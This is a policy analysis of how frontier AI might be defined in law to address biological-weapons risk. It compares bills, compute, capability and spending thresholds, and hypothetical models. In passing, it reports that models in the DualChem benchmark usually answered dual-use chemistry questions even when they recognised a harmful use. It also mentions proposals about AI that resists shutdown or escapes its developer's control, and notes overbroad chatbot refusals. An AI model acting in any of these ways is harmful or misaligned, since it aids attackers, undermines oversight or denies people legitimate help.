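The centre still does some work on weapons. With Scale AI, it developed DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. The partnership began in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as its first subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level training checked them. The questions cover areas such as how to design and make molecules.

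Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models' judgements of how dangerous a question was often differed considerably from those of experts. Even when a model recognised that a question might have a harmful use, it usually answered.

That last result is more informative than the scores. A well-designed safeguard would refuse most often when a question has high risk and little legitimate benefit, and least often when the reverse is true. The researchers found no such pattern. The models had apparently learned to recognise sensitive chemistry without learning to weigh a question's risk against its benefit. Earlier tests had used openly harmful requests, which are easier to refuse, so a model could do well on them and still help an attacker who phrased a request as ordinary research.

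Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said the team wanted to learn how much uplift a novice could get from a model. DualChem can only partly answer that, because it compares models with an answer key and has no comparison group of novices using the internet alone. The biology trials have already shown how far written scores and practical results can differ. Chemical weapons also have different practical obstacles from biological ones, so an official could not learn much about pathogens from a chemistry score. Scale says it could build similar tests for any subject the government chose.

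### The bills that name biological weapons

Members of Congress proposed to put biology back in a binding law, using several different definitions of what the law should cover.

| Proposal | What it covers | Where biology comes in | Power over a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for developers with high revenue and AI spending | Help with a CBRN or cyber weapon that is not publicly available | Commerce Secretary can suspend a model temporarily | Introduced in the House on 23 July; in committee |
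| American AI Security Act | "Covered foundation models", under regulations from the Commerce Department | NSA reviews help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | Release generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations | Introduced in the House on 10 November; in committee |
| Anthropic's draft | The largest developers, by model size and by AI revenue or research spending | Biological weapons are one of three named risks | A federal judge can halt a model at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft, not introduced |
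| AI Incident Reporting Act | Models that the Commerce Department designates by capability | Developers report chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats | Reporting only | Introduced in the House |

The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, took from a 269-page draft they had published two days after Trump signed the executive order. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's definitions of a frontier model and of catastrophic risk, but changes the wording about weapons. California's law refers to "expert-level assistance", whereas the bill refers to "assistance that is not publicly available". A model that corrected a beginner's failed experiment might not be giving expert-level help, but no public source would contain the same advice. The bill could therefore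 cover the kind of practical coaching that the uplift trials were designed to measure.

It also partly addresses the problem of start-ups with rich investors but few sales. A developer enters the "large" tier if, over three years, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The revenue threshold averages less than $17 million a year, compared with $500 million in one year under California's law. A developer enters the top tier at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and would then have to hire a licensed independent organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

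Safeguards count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking probability and size into account. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion, and a pandemic it contributed to would cost $10 trillion. If the chance of such a pandemic is one in 1,000, the expected loss is

$10 trillion × 0.001 = $10 billion

and the model passes. If the chance is one in 400, the expected loss is

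$10 trillion × 0.0025 = $25 billion

and it fails. No existing test of biological uplift can tell these two probabilities apart, so the assessor's judgement would decide the matter. The rule would also let a very profitable model carry more risk than a less useful one.

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. Raising it would spare small developers as computing gets cheaper. But the Under Secretary could not extend the rules to smaller models as better algorithms made them more capable. Like California's law, the bill would also leave out most specialised biological models.

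The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes an emergency power that would replace improvised measures like the June letter. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days on a full one. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. In return, states could no longer impose new catastrophic-risk duties of their own on developers, which would affect the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

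Anthropic's draft would make a suspension harder still. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that a model posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists the three permitted sources of that risk as a biological weapon, a cyberattack, and a model escaping its developer's control. The list omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also omits AI that improves itself, which Amodei had included in June when he proposed letting governments block dangerous releases. The policy framework behind the draft would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion. A start-up with no revenue could therefore be covered,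 although it could not fall under the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in a law that would have prevented its shutdown in June, but the requirement for proof is still defensible because withholding a model causes such large losses. However, evidence about biology rarely amounts to proof. A judge would be unlikely to suspend a model merely because its developer could not rule out the danger, and Anthropic could say no more than that about Claude Opus 4. Both the FRONTIER Act's emergency power and Anthropic's draft would be easier to use after a cyberattack, when investigators have records of what a model did, than before a biological attack.

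Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced the American AI Security Act in September and introduced it in November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to each covered model before its first release and again after a substantial modification, along with information about its training and safety tests, MeriTalk reports. The review would last 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release, which is close to the default De Mooy recommends.

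The bill would correct the main omission in Executive Order 14409, but its timetable is suited to cyber tests. Even the full 60 days would barely cover the laboratory sessions of a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, leaving no time to recruit participants or analyse results. The NSA would have to rely on question sets and on specialists questioning the model, the methods that left Anthropic in its "zone of ambiguity". It would also need biologists from elsewhere, since its own expertise is in codes and computers. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists recommends already have the clearances and could supply some of the missing expertise.

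The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced by the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would use a pure capability threshold. The Commerce Department would decide which models are capable enough to pose significant risks, and their developers would have seven days to report a dangerous discovery, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Developers would have to report capabilities as well as accidents, so a company whose tests showed that a model could help with a pathogen might have to tell the government before anyone was hurt. California's definition of an incident does not require such a report.

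### Congress after the midterm elections

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. But the elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

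The change probably improves the chances of binding rules, though not necessarily these rules. President Trump can still veto a bill. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for frontier model safety rules but considers their scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Several competing proposals concern AI systems that improve themselves or resist being shut down. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, for example, want to pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, won a seat in the House and has proposed federal safety standards that independent bodies would verify.

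## What should define the category

The bills before Congress reuse most of the tests for frontier AI that governments have tried since 2023, and those tests often give different results for the same model. Only one of the four hypothetical models below could help a beginner make a biological weapon, and no binding rule now in force clearly classifies it as frontier AI. Researchers have criticised every test, and many researchers favour combining several.

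### Four invented models

Suppose all four models are available in the United States and Europe in late 2026. A and D are about as capable overall as the best models of the day. B is well behind them except in biology.

| Invented model | Developer | Training compute | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, general-purpose | Large company | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Weak | Weak |
| B, general-purpose, free to download | Small firm | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Can help novices | Weak |
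| C, writes DNA | University laboratory | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Useful only to specialists | None |
| D, general-purpose | Same company as A | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Weak | Strong |

The next table applies each rule as written, including the executive order that Trump revoked in 2025.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition in the 2023 paper | Arguable | Yes | No | Yes |
| Executive Order 14110, written definition | Only if easy to make dangerous | Yes | No | Yes |
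| Executive Order 14110, compute thresholds | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration | Yes | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Seoul Commitments | If the company signed | No | No | If the company signed |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Yes | Only if the Commission designates it | Probably not | Yes |
| Companies' biological thresholds | No | No, since the firm has no framework | No | No |
| California's and New York's laws | Yes | No | No | Yes |
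| Executive Order 14409 | No | No | No | Probably, if the developer asks |

Only two definitions clearly cover B. Both are based on danger, and no regulator ever enforced either. The European Commission could designate B, but it would first have to learn what B can do, since a developer below the compute threshold doesn't have to notify it. It would also have to find that B's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The developer could contest that decision because B matches those models in only one subject and has few business users.

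The written definition in Biden's order covers B but not C, and the order's compute thresholds do the reverse. The definition covers B partly by luck. It requires "tens of billions" of parameters, and B has about 55 billion, trained on 15 trillion tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens would use almost the same compute, 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but would fall short of that requirement.

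A and D get the same result under every rule based on compute or the developer, although only D is dangerous. The classified cyber test distinguishes them, but A's result under Executive Order 14409 would still be "no" if A were excellent at biology instead of weak.

Only the revoked American threshold clearly includes C, so little is left of the American attempt to cover biological models. The Bletchley signatories never settled which narrow systems they meant, so C may or may not fall under their definition. Whether leaving C out is a mistake depends on which organisms' DNA its developers used for training, and none of these rules uses that as a criterion.

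### Training compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for compute, and they do not claim that it measures danger. More compute generally lowers a model's average error, lower error generally makes the model more capable, and a more capable model is generally riskier. Each of these links is loose. Suppose that each had a correlation of 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match, and that nothing else connected compute with risk. In the simplest statistical case, the correlation between compute and risk would be

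0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

That is enough to help a regulator decide where to look first, but not to decide what a company must do. Heim and Koessler reach much the same conclusion without the arithmetic. They would use compute as an "initial filter" that triggers notification and testing, then base the safeguards on the test results. They think a crude measure should trigger only light duties that a regulator can later remove. American environmental officials treat contaminated sites in a similar way. They first check whether a pollutant exceeds a set concentration, and study the risk closely only if it does.

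Compute is also hard to manipulate, because a developer who trains with less of it usually gets a worse model. By contrast, a developer may be able to lower a model's score on a particular test without weakening the model much. Heim and Koessler add that cloud companies could confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model itself. In April 2026, however, Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all still relied on figures that developers reported themselves. Software can recognise AI training in a data centre with about 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against a customer who disguises the work.

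*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) bases its main argument on timing. Governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or released it, and by then someone may have stolen or misused it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* applies this argument to biological weapons. The leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute, so a dangerous new capability would probably appear in them first. This is a good argument for watching A and D. It does not help with B, which reaches an old level of capability with less compute, so a compute threshold is better at finding the first dangerous model than later ones.

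Belfield also expected the burden to stay small, since only a few companies could afford such training, and only once or twice a year. That is becoming less true. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10²⁶, with the yearly increase itself growing. Prices explain part of this. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million, and that the number of operations a dollar buys doubles roughly every 2.1 years. If that continued until 2030, the cost would fall to

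$70 million ÷ 2^(6 ÷ 2.1) ≈ $10 million

and many ordinary firms could pass the threshold. Raising it would spare them, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler recognise both pressures and offer no formula for balancing them.

### What an operation count leaves out

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) concludes that the thresholds governments have adopted will probably fail to reduce risk. Hooker argues that no government has justified its number, and that the relationship between compute and capability is changing too fast for any fixed number to stay meaningful. For example, Aya 23, a language model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best small models rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker also notes that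 several biological models had come close to or passed the American threshold of 10²³ operations without appearing any riskier than their predecessors.

One way to build a strong small model is distillation, in which a large "teacher" model writes training material for a smaller "student". Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's analysis, warns that the student could be nearly as capable as the teacher and still stay below 10²⁵ FLOP. An explanatory passage in the EU AI Act suggests counting the compute used to generate such material. Suppose that B learned from a trillion tokens written by the 400-billion-parameter model in the first section's example. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the teacher's work adds

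2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 8 × 10²³ FLOP

and B's total rises from 5 × 10²⁴ to 5.8 × 10²⁴, still well below the European threshold. Counting the compute that trained the teacher, 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would put B above it. But under that rule, any small model that had learned from a leading chatbot's answers would count as frontier AI.

Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses when it runs. B uses about 1.1 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes. If it writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning to produce an answer instead of 1,000, it uses a hundred times as much compute and may solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong, but its training total stays the same. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made this method prominent. The much smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, although it was almost certainly too small for California's vetoed bill to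 cover.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes what regulators lose if this trend continues. While progress came mainly from bigger training runs, officials could follow it by tracking chips and electricity, and could roughly predict what the next model would be able to do. Regulators could instead try to supervise models as they run. In September 2026 Ansari examined 20 ways of doing this and found that commercial technology already existed for 15. Most depend on a company that runs the model for its customers, so they are much less effective when someone runs B on their own computer. That person could also remove any controls built into the model by training it further.

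Heim and Koessler answer that Hooker raises real problems but overlooks that a threshold can serve a modest function. They expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. Their argument supports using a threshold to trigger company reporting and testing. It does not solve the problem of B, because a model below the threshold would not trigger those tests.

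Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that is adjusted each year to cover a set percentage of new models, and would add an index of several measures. A percentage would keep the number of covered models manageable but would still exclude B. The index could include B only if it weighted biology heavily, which would make it mostly a capability test.

### Testing for the capability itself

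A compute rule uses compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) points out that a capability test removes the first proxy and therefore holds up better as algorithms improve.

California's senators tried to add such a test. The version of SB 1047 they passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators narrowed it by removing the performance test and requiring covered models to cost more than $100 million as well. Even the wider version would have missed B, because it measured general performance, and a rule meant to find B has to test ability in biology.

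The companies' experience with biological thresholds has already shown that such a test comes late and that even a long trial may give no clear answer. Someone also has to interpret the results, and a developer has a financial reason to find its own model safe.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) also object, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, that if a company comes under a law only when it discovers a dangerous capability, it has a reason not to look for one. This is a strong argument against using capability to decide who must test, but a much weaker one against using it to decide what happens after a compulsory test, because a company that avoided looking would then be breaking the law. The company could still test half-heartedly, for instance by giving the model poor instructions. Heim and Koessler therefore want testers to use further training and other improvements to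 bring out everything a model can do.

Bullock and colleagues also describe a rule based on what regulators know. Under the American law on toxic substances, a chemical counts as new if it is not on the Environmental Protection Agency's list, and nobody may manufacture a new chemical without a licence. Similarly, AI models unfamiliar to a regulator could be examined, and each could leave the category once the regulator understood its risks. Such a rule would cover B at first, whatever its size. But developers constantly publish new models and altered copies of old ones, so the regulator would need a quick way to decide which were unfamiliar enough to examine, and would probably use compute or a short test.

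### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion (an illustrative figure) on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

One argument for regulating AI developers, rather than only their models, rests on a comparison with banks. A medicine does not normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. An AI developer can likewise create danger without releasing a new model, for example by letting a spy steal a research secret or by failing to notice an employee who sabotages its safety systems.

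One of their examples is a hypothetical company with a powerful AI agent that lacks dangerous knowledge about pathogens and a much weaker model trained on sensitive biological data. As with chatbots and DNA models, the danger may come from combining the two. A rule covering the whole company would let a regulator examine that combination.

The approach also avoids some tedious disputes. Officials who count training compute must decide what to do about failed training runs and about models that keep learning while people use them. They must also decide whether to count the refinement that follows the main training run. Heim and Koessler would leave it out because it was usually about 1% of the total. By 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put it at 10% to 20%. If a developer uses 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations for the main run and that is 80% of the total, the total is

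8.5 × 10²⁵ ÷ 0.8 ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁶ FLOP

and the model passes a threshold of 10²⁶ under one method but not under the other. Two states could adopt the same number and still disagree about the model.

A spending test also leads to disputes. The sample law counts research aimed at models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing" typical human cognition, and a company could dispute which projects have that aim. A developer might also split its spending among subsidiaries to avoid the test. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already let officials treat connected companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious because there are so few firms.

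A threshold based on AI spending rather than total revenue would largely answer Bommasani and colleagues' objection that company-size tests include firms from other industries. It would also cover start-ups with rich investors and no sales, but would still miss an efficient developer that spends less than the threshold.

B's developer is that kind of firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that models well behind the frontier might one day let many people make biological weapons, and write that "we do not have any very good answer" for regulating such models. If only a few firms built them, a second set of company rules might work. Restricting who may possess them would endanger personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure. Their proposal is incomplete as an answer to biological weapons, but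 their case for supervising the leading companies would still hold, since those companies would create risks of their own.

The company-wide view has gained support as a way to check developers, regardless of the test used to select them. Brundage and many co-authors, including both Ball and Ramakrishnan, want auditors to examine a developer's security, internal use of AI and decision-making as well as its models. They define frontier AI as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. This definition is broader than the Bletchley Declaration's, but it still stops covering a model that falls more than a year behind, even while people keep using downloaded copies.

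### Leaving the decision to security officials

Security officials can know things that legislators and university researchers do not, such as which groups are seeking weapons and what those groups cannot yet do. They can also write test questions too dangerous to publish and compare a model's answers with classified research.

Bullock and colleagues explain that an American agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer them, which takes from several months to several years. But agencies can also act quickly, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it restricted two Anthropic models with a letter.

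The same freedom makes decisions hard to predict or contest. ARI's plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, says the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models based on "unspecified criteria". ARI advocates for federal AI rules, and Executive Order 14409 is formally voluntary, but the claim has some support in the public record, which includes Anthropic's shutdown and the delay that the White House requested for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A company that cannot find out the standard cannot tell whether officials apply it equally to its competitors.

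Appeals are weak for a related reason. When a developer joins a voluntary framework and then holds back a model at officials' request, there may be no formal order for a judge to review. Lawfare describes an alternative that the executive branch has been considering, a self-regulatory organisation to which all frontier developers would belong. Its rules would have the force of law, and members could appeal first to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would control such a body, but it would give developers a clear way to appeal.

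Security agencies have little reason to deal with harms outside their field. The NSA would have no cause to designate a model for bias in hiring, whereas the European Commission could act because of the model's reach. An agency with a security mandate may still overlook biological weapons, since the current benchmark measures hacking.

Designation therefore suits urgent decisions about a particular model better than defining a whole category. An official with intelligence about a planned attack needs the power to act before a legislature can, but a developer deciding whether to hire biosecurity staff next year needs a written rule to plan around.

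### Combining the tests

Regulators can use compute to identify the models that deserve attention, then base developers' obligations on what those models can do. Several of the cases already work partly this way.

| Rule | What selects the model or company | What depends on capability |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Compute | Only the content of the reports |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Compute, or designation by the Commission | Safeguards, and whether the company may release the model |
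| California's SB 53 | Compute and revenue | Safeguards that the company sets for itself |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Compute, with revenue and spending for the heavier duties | Whether safeguards are adequate, and whether officials can suspend the model |

Executive Order 14409 does not belong in the table, because it starts with capability and attaches almost no duties to the result.

Toner and Fist describe two ways to build a combined rule. Legislators can start with a narrow test, such as a very high compute threshold, and add criteria that bring in more models, or they can start with a broad test and let companies earn an exemption. American copyright law takes the second approach. Many websites could be liable for what their users post, but the law protects those that remove infringing material when notified. The EU AI Act uses both methods, since the Commission can add a model below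 the threshold and exempt one above it.

Suppose that developers release 1,000 general-purpose models in a year, and that five of them could help a novice make a weapon. A thorough test costs $1 million per model and detects a dangerous one nine times in ten. A compute threshold selects 40 models, including four of the five dangerous ones. Testing only those 40 would cost $40 million instead of $1 billion, but one dangerous model would go untested.

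| Method | Cost | Dangerous models found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Test every model thoroughly | $1 billion | 4.5 |
| Test only the 40 above the threshold | $40 million | 3.6 |
| Also give the other 960 a $10,000 quick test, and test the 30 highest scorers thoroughly | About $80 million | 4.5 |

The last row assumes that the fifth dangerous model is among the 30 highest scorers, which is reasonable for biology because a model that does badly on simple questions is unlikely to be much help. The filter alone cuts the cost by 96%, but the model it misses could be one like B, which nobody can withdraw once people have downloaded it. The quick test could catch B and costs far less than testing every model thoroughly.

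Legislators could apply the quick test only to models that a developer plans to make freely downloadable, above a low threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP. Anderljung and colleagues suggested minimal requirements for open models at about that level. A small firm could afford to run a set of biology questions before publishing, and most firms would have no further duties. The rule would cover releases that present laws leave almost entirely to the developer's discretion, but it would not stop a developer in a country without the rule, or someone who later trained the model on dangerous data.

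Whatever combination legislators choose, somebody has to keep it current. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached the limit, so the government raised it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became useless, and Bullock and colleagues report that the controls were ineffective at best for several years. They add that American agencies now need clearer instructions from Congress. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. If Congress lets an agency adjust only a compute number, the agency may be unable to switch to another measure when compute stops being useful. The FRONTIER Act would give officials even less room, because they could only raise its number.

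### Controlling materials and users instead

Every rule so far starts from the model. A government worried only about biological weapons could instead control who obtains dangerous organisms, synthetic DNA and laboratory equipment. Like DNA screening, these controls would apply regardless of which model, if any, an attacker had used.

The table below uses the invented figures from the first section to roughly compare the chance that a whole weapons project succeeds in three cases: with a model's help, without access to the model, and with the model's help but half the chance of obtaining materials and equipment.

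| Person and help | With the model | Model removed completely | Access to materials halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, model adds knowledge | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.45% |
| Novice, model adds knowledge and skill | 2.7% | 0.5% | 1.35% |
| Trained scientist, model adds knowledge | 23.3% | 22.8% | 11.6% |

If models supply only knowledge, halving access to materials reduces the risk from novices slightly more than removing the model does, but removing the model does more if models can also teach practical skill. For trained scientists, controlling materials matters a great deal, while controlling the model hardly matters. The middle column also overstates what controlling the model can achieve, since nobody can remove a model like B.

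Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, gives another reason for caution about rules on models. He considers it broadly feasible to regulate how people apply AI within a country, but thinks frontier development around the world is much harder to control because governments cannot verify compliance as they could with earlier dual-use technologies. An inspector can look for a fermenter or ask for a DNA company's order records, but would find it harder to establish what models a rival has trained in its data centre.

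Controls on users fall between the two approaches. A company that runs its own model can check customers' identities and let only verified scientists ask the most sensitive questions. This would suit C if the university offered the model as an online service, and it would spare most researchers the broad refusals they now get from some chatbots. Such checks cannot work for a model that anyone can download. General rules on use are less promising, because making a biological weapon is already a crime and an attacker will ignore requirements such as completing a risk assessment.

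Controls on materials also have gaps, as DNA screening shows, and they don't show a government what models can do. Only developers can test a model before release, and only the companies that run models can see when someone repeatedly asks for dangerous help. A government that relied entirely on guarding laboratories might not discover that models had begun to teach practical skill until after an attack or a near miss.

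Biological risk is a clearer reason to require testing than to create a separate class of frontier models with a full set of obligations. The testing requirement should cover some models much less capable than the leading ones, and it matters less for a leading model once a short test has cleared it. The broader category also has to be based on other risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, where no supplier of DNA or laboratory equipment is in a position to prevent the harm.
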